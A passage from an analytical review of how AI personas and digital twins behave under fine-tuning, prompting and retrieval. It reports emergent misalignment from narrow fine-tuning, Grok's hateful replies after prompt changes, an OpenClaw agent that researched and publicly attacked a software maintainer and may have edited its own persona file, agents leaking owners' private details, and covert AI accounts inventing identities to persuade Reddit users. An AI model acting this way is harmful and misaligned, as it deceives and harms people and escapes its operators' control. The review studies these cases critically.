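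A few thousand examples of bad code can change a model's whole character, while 10,000 examples of good behaviour barely change its conduct in one kind of test. The difference may lie in what the examples imply about the character. Harmful code with no innocent explanation suggests a malicious author, whereas an assistant that carries on with its work when it could have cheated gives little indication of why it did so. This interpretation fits both the security-course control and the results with explanations, but no experiment compared all these cases directly.

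The work by Kutasov and colleagues suggests adding the reasons behind the bus driver's opinions to the training data. Five hundred complaints about route 14 may teach the model only to complain about route 14. A few pages on why the driver cares about late buses, such as the hospital cleaners who rode the last one home for thirty years, might do more to help the model react as the driver would to a proposal to close the station toilets. The study was about ethical conduct in an assistant, so it is a guess that this would work for an individual's opinions.

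### An adapter trained on hostile or partisan posts

An operator might fine-tune a model on hostile posts because most of the driver's 500 posts are abuse aimed at the council, or because the twin is of a real partisan who mainly posts insults. *SoK* (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on toxic and harmless selections from Civil Comments, a collection of readers' comments on news sites, then tested them on programming, an unrelated task. Training on comments led the models to write code with more security weaknesses, even when the code worked, and toxic comments made the effect worse. The comments came from many people, so the experiment doesn't show what training on one person's posts would do.

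Any more specific prediction is inferred from other kinds of data. The most likely side effect is hostility on other subjects, because abuse is a style, like flattery, and flattery carried over almost completely. Dangerous advice is less certain, because insulting a councillor is very different from recommending the wrong dose of a medicine, and anger on behalf of stranded passengers implies a different character from cruelty for its own sake.

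A model fine-tuned on posts attacking one party's transport policy might also adopt a typical opponent's views on taxes or immigration. In a digital twin, this would misrepresent the person even if every answer were harmless. The fine-tuned survey twins lost individual detail on new questions, so the operator shouldn't expect the adapter to preserve the views on which a person differs from a typical opponent of that party.

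The format of the posts may matter. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, while artificial pairs of instructions and responses made from the same content did. A person's posts are human-written, which is reassuring, but operators usually train on them as replies to messages, which resembles the instruction-response format. The comparison changed both the writing and the format, so it doesn't show which made the difference.

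An operator could test whether hostile posts or fine-tuning itself makes the answers worse by training a second adapter on the same number of mild posts. Both adapters, and the original model with a driver prompt, would answer the same questions about medicine, vaccines, other politicians and computer security. If only the hostile adapter gives worse answers, the hostility is probably the cause. If both do, fine-tuning itself is the more likely cause. Running the questions with and without the driver prompt would show whether the change is tied to the persona.

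A prompt can do harm without changing the model's weights. Prompted personas in the long conversation experiments complied with more harmful requests than plain models did, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work in which narrow examples in the context produced broad misalignment. Thirty abusive posts in a prompt could therefore affect answers about vaccines while the posts remain there.

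Harmful behavior is harder for the operator to undo when it comes from fine-tuning than when it comes from a prompt. In a small test by Zhao and colleagues, a malicious system prompt made Qwen3-4B accept 76.1% of harmful requests, and without the prompt it accepted none. After they fine-tuned the model to accept such requests, it accepted all of them with no prompt, and an explicit instruction to refuse only lowered this to 26.2%. A deleted prompt can still have an effect, however, if the software retrieves the abusive replies written under it or the operator trains the next adapter on them.

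## Field studies and incidents involving AI accounts on live platforms

Field evidence shows how personas behave in real use, but it is harder to tell whether the prompt, the context or the weights caused a behaviour than in a laboratory, where researchers choose what the model reads. On a live platform, strangers write much of the context, operators change several things at once, and outsiders rarely see the instructions.

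Much of this evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where humans are supposed only to watch. Each agent is a language model that software runs repeatedly and lets take actions, such as reading a feed and posting replies. Most Moltbook agents use OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw builds the system prompt from text files. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, AGENTS.md sets its operating rules, HEARTBEAT.md lists what to do each time it runs, and MEMORY.md holds notes from earlier sessions. These files change the model's context but not its weights, so Moltbook provides plenty of evidence about prompting and almost none about fine-tuning.

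### Thirteen agents for a week

For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. Software woke each agent every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions per agent. Every agent had the same checklist: answer replies, read the 25 newest posts, comment on three, vote, follow other agents, and post if it had something to say. A control agent used OpenClaw's default files and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the other twelve, four had a different SOUL.md, four a different model, and four different rules in AGENTS.md.

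| What changed | Agent | Words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Control | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Personality file | Oracle | 9 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Personality file | Mirror | 84 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Personality file | Contrarian | 122 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Personality file | Explainer | 261 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Model | GPT 5.4 | 96 | 15.4 | 1 |
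| Model | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 191 | 20.2 | 1 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | 216 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Rules | Drifter | 66 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Rules | Sentinel | 85 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Rules | Maverick | 89 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Rules | Ghost | 93 | 7.0 | 11 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the personality file has the strongest effect, mainly because average length ranged from 9 to 261 words across the four files. But those lengths largely reflect the files' instructions. Oracle's file includes the instruction that one precise sentence beats a paragraph, while Explainer's calls for analogies, examples and structured long responses. If all four files had specified 80 words, the range would probably have been small. The agents did follow their instructions on a busy public forum, and Oracle also asked no questions, which its file bans. These results don't show that personality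 matters more than the choice of model, because the researchers decided how extreme to make the files.

The four substituted models all had the default SOUL.md, which only says to be concise when needed and thorough when it matters, yet their average lengths ranged from 96 to 216 words. When a prompt leaves something open, the model's default behavior determines it. The bus driver's operator could switch models without changing the prompt and find the account writing twice as much.

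With one agent per condition, the smaller differences mean very little. Hundreds of posts by one agent are repeated measurements of a single history, and a second copy with identical files might have settled in different communities. The agent without memory visited more communities than the one with memory under cautious rules (11 for Ghost, compared with 4), but fewer under permissive rules (5 for Drifter, compared with 8). Wilson and colleagues suggest that having no memory kept Ghost from forming habits, but that doesn't explain Drifter's lower count. The reversal could be a real interaction or chance.

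The message that woke the agents also varied. It told the control and personality agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", told the rules agents to follow their AGENTS.md, and told the model agents only to engage with the platform. All four model agents disagreed more often than the control and all four rules agents disagreed less, so the wake-up message may explain part of both results. The four model agents all received the same message, so comparisons among them avoid this problem. The published figures are averages over the whole week, so they don't show whether any persona faded.

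### When the platform rewrites everyone's instructions

Moltbook provided a much larger, unplanned test of prompting. OpenClaw agents that join the platform fetch a checklist from its server every 30 minutes, so Moltbook can change part of the prompt for tens of thousands of agents at once. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of the instruction files to date six changes, then compared the agents' behaviour before and after each one in a collection of 1.3 million posts.

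The paper concludes that hard limits work and that agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes an explicit checklist step. The data only partly support this. After the platform limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 per agent, but posts fell only from 3.8 to 3.6, still above the stated limit of three.

Another change added an instruction for agents not to post cryptocurrency promotion in the main community. Such posts fell by 83%, from 24,055 a day to 4,167, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because posting of every kind had dropped sharply. If their share had stayed at 40.5%, there would have been only about 4,700 a day, so the instruction can account for little of the fall.

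In March the platform rewrote the checklist. One new line told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Another made answering comments on their own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the original author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after this change, and none of the six comparisons has a control group. Still, an explicit checklist instruction evidently doesn't always have a visible effect, and an operator has to measure whether it does.

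Some traits, including the agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary across communities, stayed the same through all six changes, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to the underlying models. In their public profiles, 62% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology and 18% as helpers or assistants. These descriptions seem to reflect the default assistant character, though many owners may never have edited the default files.

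### Do agents respond to one another?

Studies of Moltbook seem to disagree about this. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found almost no response. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten and picked out the most and least popular in each group. If agents learned from votes, the next ten posts should have moved closer in meaning to the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones:

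net progress = (change in distance from unpopular posts) − (change in distance from popular posts)

The results centred on zero and looked much the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post also didn't make an agent's next twenty posts more like that post, compared with a random post from the same day.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents respond strongly to rewards. The agents with the highest vote totals made about 60% of their posts after their most popular one. For 71% of the 9,214 agents with enough data, posts after the most popular one were less similar to the agent's public profile than earlier posts, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

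Both findings can be true, because an agent can post more after a success without changing what it writes about. Only Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents moved towards whatever earned the votes, which is different from moving away from a profile.

Their comparison with shuffled votes is also a better control than a simple before-and-after comparison. An agent that stays active for a long time after a popular post will collect more votes in total, which could produce the 60% without any response to reward. For agents in the middle of the ranking, the figure was only about 35%, so they had posted more before their peak than after it. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* that the average post drew 31.7 comments in the forum's first eleven days and 1.7 by mid-February. If votes followed the same pattern, an agent's most popular post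 would tend to be an early one. Similarity to the profile declined over an agent's first week anyway, so almost any dividing line would show a fall.

Spam could exaggerate that fall. Feng and colleagues found that 57.2% of the posts in their data were commands for creating a cryptocurrency token, and agents published most of those on 9 February. These commands don't resemble any agent's profile, so if they stayed in the comparison, an agent that had a popular post in January and created tokens in February would appear to have drifted from its persona because of the votes. The date of collection matters for the same reason. Chen and colleagues collected posts on 9 February and again a week later, by which time the platform had deleted 57,093 of them, including 89% of those from 9 February.

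The studies also disagree about community norms. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no sign that agents enforce them, based partly on the fact that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received any downvotes. Feng and colleagues found 305 complaints among 886 posts discussing the token spam. Some agents therefore object in writing, but hardly any downvote comments, and 305 complaints is a tiny number on a forum with over a million posts.

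Long-term measures may also miss brief responses, since an agent can be easily influenced within a thread yet show no change over a month. *MoltGraph* (2026) found that in one community, comments by three particular agents drew further comments from others 97% of the time, usually within a few hours. This is weak evidence of cause, since a busy thread attracts comments anyway. *Got a Secret?* (2026) argues, partly from its own simulations, that agents can be influenced by what is in their context without adopting a community's norms. This fits how the models work, since a post has no lasting effect unless the software saves something from it.

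*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that activity and popularity on Moltbook are distributed much as they are in human communities. This doesn't show whether individual agents keep to their personas, because a group can have a realistic distribution of activity even if none of its members do.

### Humans behind the agents

Some Moltbook posts may not show an agent's own behaviour at all. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human involvement from timing, since an agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

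CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li measured the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the time between posts for 9,838 agents with at least five posts. Li counts the 15.3% with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced. Most of the viral posts about consciousness and hostility to humans came from accounts with irregular timing or other signs of human involvement.

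The cut-offs are fragile, though. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours during the fourteen-day study. An agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would have 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, giving an average of 4.5 hours, a standard deviation of 4.6 and a CoV of 1.02. Unless the calculation excludes the shutdown, this perfectly regular agent counts as human-influenced. The platform also changed how often agents checked in during this period, which would make their timing less regular. The study gives good reason to distrust dramatic screenshots, but its percentages are rough.

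### Agents that resemble their owners

Feng and colleagues also found that agents mostly ignore the personas declared in their public profiles. Only 5.8% of posts passed a threshold for matching the agent's profile that 5% of random pairings would pass. This doesn't show whether agents follow SOUL.md, the private persona file, because each agent writes its own profile when it registers. An agent could follow its SOUL.md closely and still have posts unlike its profile. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, where the files are known, behaviour matched them well.

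Owners can shape an agent without describing themselves to it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' accounts on X and compared 43 features of their writing, from favourite topics to punctuation. On 37 of them, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher. The correlations were small, with a median of 0.067 and a maximum of 0.174, for the use of capital letters. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work that found correlations of only 0.10 to 0.15 between the same person's style on two platforms.

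Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded from similar accounts that agents rarely inherit their creator's identity, because the profiles of agents and creators overlapped by only 1.9%. The findings are compatible, since a weak tendency toward resemblance can exist across ten thousand pairs even when almost no individual agent looks like its owner. These agents are too unlike their owners to be called digital twins.

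How the resemblance arises is unclear. It was about as strong among agents with no public profile, and pairs that were alike in one respect tended to be alike in others. Luo and colleagues think the agents pick it up from everyday use, since an agent may also handle its owner's documents and messages. A detailed SOUL.md could also produce the resemblance, but the researchers couldn't read those files.

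Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of agents had publicly disclosed personal information about their owners, including their jobs, health and finances. Agents that resembled their owners more were slightly more likely to do so. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md says that private things stay private, but these disclosures suggest that operators shouldn't rely on that instruction. It is safer to keep private records out of anything a public account can read.

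### Creator twins and what their audience knows

Companies that sell digital twins of public figures have more control over the sources. In Meta's AI Studio, creators choose which Instagram content their AI uses and set limits on its topics, so the documented methods are some form of retrieval and prompting. Meta's announcement doesn't describe fine-tuning a separate model for each creator.

Delphi, which sells conversational versions of authors, coaches and other experts, asks customers to upload podcasts, videos and documents. Pinecone, which supplies Delphi's search database, describes a retrieval system that keeps each customer's material in its own section and fetches relevant passages during a conversation. Delphi calls the upload "training", which can mislead buyers because the process Pinecone describes is retrieval.

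Retrieval suits this business because a creator who changes their mind or loses a sponsor can replace a record the same day. Neither company describes testing its twins against answers the creators gave separately, so it's unclear how faithful the twins are.

The creator agrees to the imitation, and a label tells the audience that a machine is replying. But people who appear in the creator's uploaded recordings or messages may not have consented to the imitation or the automated replies.

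### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts in their forum. People post opinions there, invite others to argue against them, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* describes an experiment that ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and compared three versions. The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the analysis covered the 478 that had not been deleted.

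| Version | What the model had | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% |
| Personalised | The post and the author's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model fine-tuned on forum comments that had earned deltas | 9% |

The draft reports a figure of about 3% for ordinary human comments. Another language model had inferred the personal attributes from each author's posting history.

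This is a rare live comparison of prompting and fine-tuning, but it measured persuasion instead of persona fidelity. If the 478 posts were split about evenly, each percentage has a standard error of two to three points. The gap between 17% and 18% is well within chance, so there is no sign that the personal information helped. The gap between 17% and 9% is about twice its standard error, which suggests a real difference. Fine-tuning may have made the model write more like people on the forum, who are less persuasive than the prompted models were. The fine-tuned accounts would then be better imitations despite being less persuasive, though nobody tested this.

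In some comments, the accounts also invented identities, claiming to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers may have given deltas because they believed these invented experiences, so the results don't show how persuasive the arguments would have been from an account labelled as AI.

The moderators objected that nobody had agreed to take part, that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and that the accounts had used personal information and false identities to manipulate people. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's posts without experimenting on its members. They also said the team had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee. In one prompt, the team falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

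The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had read every comment to check for harm before it was posted, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They apologised for the disruption. But checking comments for harm doesn't answer the objection, because an experiment can wrong people without obviously harming them.

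The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the case became public and Reddit threatened legal action, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish. The figures therefore come from a short draft, which gives much less detail than a full paper would.

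### Grok in May and July 2025

Unlike field studies, incidents are unplanned, and people hear about them because the behaviour was shocking. They therefore can't show how often a persona fails or which route fails most, but they can show that a failure is possible. They can also support an explanation when an operator removes a suspected cause and the behaviour stops.

On 14 May 2025, the @grok account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI, as the developer was then called, said someone had made an unauthorised change to the account's prompt early that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees changing them without review and to monitor replies around the clock.

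The change was fairly clearly made through the system prompt, since a standing instruction there would likely produce replies about South Africa under posts on other subjects. xAI didn't publish the text of the change or name the person responsible, so the motive and the exact wording remain unknown.

The July incident had more to do with the posts Grok was answering. On 8 July, the account praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later, xAI said in a statement that an update to the software around the model had brought back a set of old instructions for 16 hours. Its engineers tested the instructions separately and blamed a few lines, including directions to Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Another line was "Reply to the post just like a human,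 keep it engaging".

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to follow the thread at the expense of its other values, so it answered hateful posts with hateful replies. The replies therefore depended on both the prompt and the thread. "Match the tone" is a reasonable style instruction for a bus driver persona chatting about timetables, but in an abusive thread it amounts to an instruction to be abusive. An operator who tested the prompt only with friendly messages would miss this problem.

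xAI also said the cause was independent of the underlying model. That is harder to accept in full. Removing a line and seeing the behaviour stop shows that the line was necessary under those conditions, but it doesn't show that any model would have behaved the same way. The weights determine how a model interprets "engaging" and how far it will go to match a hostile tone. Running the same instructions and threads through several models would have tested this, and xAI published no such comparison. A company also has an interest in blaming a line it can delete instead of a model it sells.

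The July case also shows a limit of publishing prompts. A published prompt file helps outsiders only if it matches what the software sends to the model, and in July the damaging instructions came in through other code.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected the change because the task was meant for human newcomers. The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published an article accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh described the incident in a blog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

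The context is the best-documented part, because the rejected code, the discussion and the article were all public. The article was about the rejection, which it discussed at length.

An anonymous person who said they ran the agent later released what they said was its prompt file, SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a programming god and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack people. The person said they had given the agent little supervision, hadn't told it to write the article, and hadn't read the article before it was published.

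If this is accurate, a few ordinary-sounding lines about confidence, a rejection and the ability to publish were enough to produce a personal attack. But it comes from someone with a reason to play down their own part. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, points out that harmful posts there needn't reflect an agent's own intent, because a human can configure an agent to produce them. A human can also configure an agent to write harmful posts on a blog.

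It is also uncertain whether the agent changed its own personality. OpenClaw can let an agent edit its SOUL.md, and the operator suspected that the agent had added some of the combative lines itself. Wilson and colleagues cite the case as documented personality drift and blocked their own agents from editing the file. That was a sensible precaution, but "documented" is too strong without a dated history of the file showing who added each line.

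Least is known about the model weights. The operator said they had switched between models from several companies, and nobody has established which one wrote the article. There is no evidence that anyone had fine-tuned a model for this agent. It is not known whether another model would have accepted the rejection politely.

Researchers could test this by giving several models the same SOUL.md and the same rejection a few hundred times, then repeating the test without the line about not backing down. This would show how often the behavior occurs, which a single incident can't, and whether the personality file was needed to produce it.

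Disclosure didn't prevent the harm in this case. Shambaugh knew the account was an AI agent because its website said so, but he didn't know who was running it, so he had nobody to ask for a correction. When an AI account can publish claims about real people, the name of someone who can take a post down is more useful to the person it describes than a label saying "AI".

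## How personas are scored and where the scores mislead

Scoring how closely an account resembles a retired bus driver is harder than counting how often a model attacks a software maintainer, because readers can recognize an attack fairly easily. Researchers score personas using human readers, other language models, questionnaires and interrogation, but a poor persona can do well on any of these measures.

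### What human readers notice

In the simplest test, people read a post and say whether a human or a machine wrote it. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, had two models rewrite six real posts from before 2020, then showed 214 people one original and three rewritten posts each. The readers were right 49.1% of the time, wrong 37.7% and undecided 13.2%. They recognised 67.3% of the human posts but only 43.0% of the rewritten ones, because they tended to assume a human author. Telling the model not to sound like AI made its posts slightly easier to recognise. Readers identified 44.6% of those posts, compared with 38.7% when the model was told just to refine the text.

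Those posts began as human drafts, which probably made them harder to recognise. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested tweets that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from a short description of a topic and a stance. Readers trying to spot the AI tweets were right 61.2% of the time before the model was fine-tuned and 53.9% after it was fine-tuned on 2,000 unrelated tweets. The training data came from many people, so this is evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model how tweets are generally written. Both scores were also close to the 50% expected from guessing, which leaves a test like this little room to distinguish between two good methods.

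Results also depend on the readers. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), most people performed near chance in earlier experiments, but people who use language models daily for writing identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes one in which participants knew beforehand that their conversation partner might be a chatbot, and their estimated accuracy was 85%.

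Text that fools people can still contain many signs that an AI wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of human texts in English. Their documents averaged 751 words, so a 30-word post would presumably be harder to classify.

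An account could also pass as human while being nothing like the particular person it is meant to be, such as the bus driver. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), a judge chats with a person and a model at the same time and picks which one is human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt as the human in 73% of games, according to *Who are you?*

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that friends and strangers ranked imitations of the same person differently. A volunteer supplied ten years of private messages, and several versions of Qwen 2.5 7B answered 60 questions as that person. Five strangers and seven friends then ranked the answers, with the volunteer's real answers mixed in. The strangers preferred one simulation, which had a memory system but no fine-tuning, to the real answers. The friends ranked the real answers first more often than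 those of any simulation.

The same experiment helps fill a gap left by the earlier ones, because it trained a private adapter on one person's large archive. The friends preferred the adapter to retrieval in 60.8% of comparisons. They preferred the two together to retrieval alone in 69.4%, and to the adapter alone in 61.4%. The adapter helped more with everyday chat, while retrieval and memory helped more with opinions and preferences, as the mechanisms suggest. The evidence comes from only one person, seven friends and a small model.

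Even friends can favour an answer that sounds like the volunteer over one that is closer to the volunteer's real view. One question was whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower pace of small ones, and the real answer was big cities. The fine-tuned model replied, "Ah, that's a tough one. Both have their own appeal! What about you?" Friends ranked that slightly above two answers that leaned towards big cities but sounded less like the volunteer.

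Small samples make it even easier for a twin to pass. In *Who are you?*, friends chatted with the real author and with a twin built from a prompt and retrieval, and picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. That is not statistically distinguishable from guessing, but the usual threshold required at least 15 correct rounds. Friends who could tell the difference 65% of the time would miss that threshold in about three out of four experiments of this size. The comparison with human impersonators is more informative. When one friend impersonated another, the judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, so telling people apart by text is hard even when no AI is involved.

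The friends who caught the twin often did so because it overdid the author's style. It repeated the same pair of emojis, opened three messages with "Yo bruh", and started a conversation with a phrase the author usually saves for the end. It also ignored an insult that the author would have answered. If the score were a count of favourite expressions, the first three faults would raise it and the fourth would not affect it.

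### AI judges and how far they agree

Friends are hard to recruit, so most experiments use another language model as the judge. Some of these AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), the scores GPT-5.1 gave for role-play correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. In *TwinVoice*, Cohen's kappa was 0.646 between the judge and people and 0.673 between people, though on only 50 items.

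Good agreement on one measure doesn't guarantee good agreement on another. The overall kappa for the 100-round conversations was 0.65, but when Luz de Araujo and colleagues separated the measures, kappa ranged from 0.96 to 0.12. It was 0.44 for how well a character followed role-specific instructions, and lowest on a measure where several answers were often equally acceptable.

A single overall score is also less reliable than separate ones. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026), a Qwen judge's accuracy on a difficult personality test was 0.36 when it gave one overall score and 0.61 to 0.62 when it scored task, stance or style separately. Stronger judges may have fewer such problems. *PersonaEval* (2025) found that the best models then available identified the speaker in a dialogue about 69% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people, but models have improved a great deal since.

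Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, show how disagreement between judges affects a result. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Ministral 8B on about 582,000 examples. Most were forum posts by people with known Myers-Briggs types, and the rest were everyday dialogues that a classifier had labelled. The Myers-Briggs test puts people in one of two categories on each of four dimensions, and psychologists have criticised its reliability. Each model wrote 225 dialogues between two speakers with assigned types, such as neighbours arguing about masks in a supermarket. Three AI judges read the dialogues and guessed the speakers' types.

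To measure agreement, Krabbe and Shi used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two judges label each speaker "thinking" or "feeling" and would disagree half the time by chance. If they disagree on 30% of speakers, α is 1 − 0.3/0.5, or 0.4, even though they agree on the other 70%. The usual advice is to draw firm conclusions only when α is at least 0.8, and tentative ones when it is at least 0.667.

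The table shows results for the prompted original first, then for the version with the smaller adapter. Accuracy is how often the judges' consensus matched the assigned type.

| Dimension | Qwen accuracy | Qwen α | Ministral accuracy | Ministral α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introvert or extravert | 53.3% → 45.8% | 0.428 → 0.555 | 59.6% → 46.2% | 0.435 → 0.452 |
| Sensing or intuition | 60.4% → 52.9% | 0.024 → 0.045 | 62.0% → 50.0% | 0.164 → 0.086 |
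| Thinking or feeling | 79.1% → 77.8% | 0.691 → 0.540 | 82.0% → 73.8% | 0.621 → 0.453 |
| Judging or perceiving | 72.9% → 67.3% | 0.583 → 0.457 | 76.0% → 63.3% | 0.654 → 0.382 |

Fine-tuning didn't make any dimension easier to recognise, even with a larger adapter. All but one of the drops in the table were statistically significant. But of the 24 figures for agreement between judges, covering the two original models and four fine-tuned ones, only one (0.691) reached even the lower threshold. On sensing and intuition, the judges agreed barely more than they would by chance. For example, when a speaker said they wouldn't have believed six months ago that everyone would have to wear masks, two judges saw an abstract thinker imagining possibilities, and the third saw a practical thinker concerned with the present.

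Random disagreement between judges usually hides a difference between two models, so it doesn't easily explain why the original models did better every time. A bias shared by the judges could explain it. An untrained model told to play a "feeling" person may produce a textbook version that is easy to label. Real people of that type mostly write about other things, and a model trained on their posts may do the same. Caricatures would then score higher than realistic imitations. The experiment can't distinguish this from a real loss of role-playing ability. The training data may also have suited the task badly. For example, one speaker in the data followed harsh criticism with "Love you lots!", as people do online.

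Hiding which model wrote each reply may not make an AI judge impartial. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Using judges from several companies would at least show whether the ranking depends on which company's model is judging.

### Questionnaires and the pattern of answers

People's answers to the items on a personality questionnaire follow a pattern. For example, someone who worries a lot usually also gets upset easily. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tested whether twins' answers to Big Five questionnaires follow the same pattern. A trait score means the same thing for twins and people only if the items work the same way for both.

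The study distinguished two levels of similarity. Configural invariance means that the items fall into the same groups, with the worry items in one and the tidiness items in another. Metric invariance also requires the strength of each item's tie to its group, called its loading, to be the same.

Gemma 4 31B reproduced the expected five groups of items in the study's first questionnaire at every level of information about the people, including when the prompt contained only the task. A model can therefore pass the first test without any personal information, presumably because it has learned from its training text which items belong together. No comparison between twins and people passed the second test. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, often stronger in the twins.

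We would expect stronger loadings if a twin answers from a general idea of the person. For example, a twin told that a bus driver is irritable gives an irritable answer to every item about temper. The real driver is furious about fares but calm about parking, and so gives more mixed answers. A researcher who checks only whether the items fit together would prefer the twin's more consistent answers.

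Twins can also pass even if they ignore the date they are supposed to be answering from. In another part of the study, the twins answered questions from one stage of the COVID-19 pandemic. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 when the date or the news in the prompt changed, although the models usually recognised the date when asked. A live account would need to react to such changes.

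### Interrogating a persona

Questionnaire items don't build on earlier answers, so they are a weak test for contradictions. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from a declassified report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. A model asks a persona ten basic questions about age, work and family, then 40 more that each build on the persona's earlier answers. As it does so, it also searches the web to check places and organisations the persona mentions. It then repeats the first ten questions.

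Some contradictions appear only when several answers are compared. One persona named its spouse, then said the spouse had died in 2004, and later gave 2018 as the date on the marriage certificate. Any two of those answers could be true together.

An obvious way to avoid contradictions is to say nothing, so Kim and colleagues combine two rates:

internal consistency = 2 × C × N / (C + N)

C is the share of turns with a substantive answer, and N is the share of later answers that don't contradict earlier ones. The combined score is high only when both C and N are high. The interrogation was run on 63 people and on ten personas from each of eight systems.

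| Group | Substantive answers | Free of contradiction | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Nemotron personas | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Character.ai | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| *Twin-2K-500* twins | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Consistent LLM to contradict its persona less. The model scored slightly better than people on contradictions, but it gave a substantive answer in only a fifth of its turns. Its training had covered a few kinds of conversation, which did not include interrogation.

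The check against real-world facts has a different weakness. A talkative persona that invents things can outscore an honest person, because the score combines how often a persona makes checkable claims with how often those claims pass the check. Character.ai's personas scored 0.71, above the 0.66 for people, because they made many more checkable claims, even though a smaller share of their claims passed (0.79 compared with 0.95).

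People scored slightly below perfect on the repeated questions because some replied that they had already answered. Some personas failed much more seriously, including one whose birth year changed from 1999 to 1944. A persona could still pass the whole interrogation and be wrong about its person throughout, since nobody compares its answers with the real person's. Drift scores can also leave out this comparison. The score in Luo and Laban (2026), *SPASM*, for example, compares a persona's later answers with its own first ones.

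An AI account should sometimes refuse to answer. The real bus driver probably wouldn't give a stranger a spouse's full legal name, and the account shouldn't either.

Kim and colleagues point out that the two fine-tuned systems came last overall and the best three used prompting or retrieval. But all five prompted or retrieval-based systems ran on Gemini 3 Flash, while the fine-tuned ones ran on other models, so the ranking could reflect the models as much as the methods.

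### What makes a comparison of routes unfair

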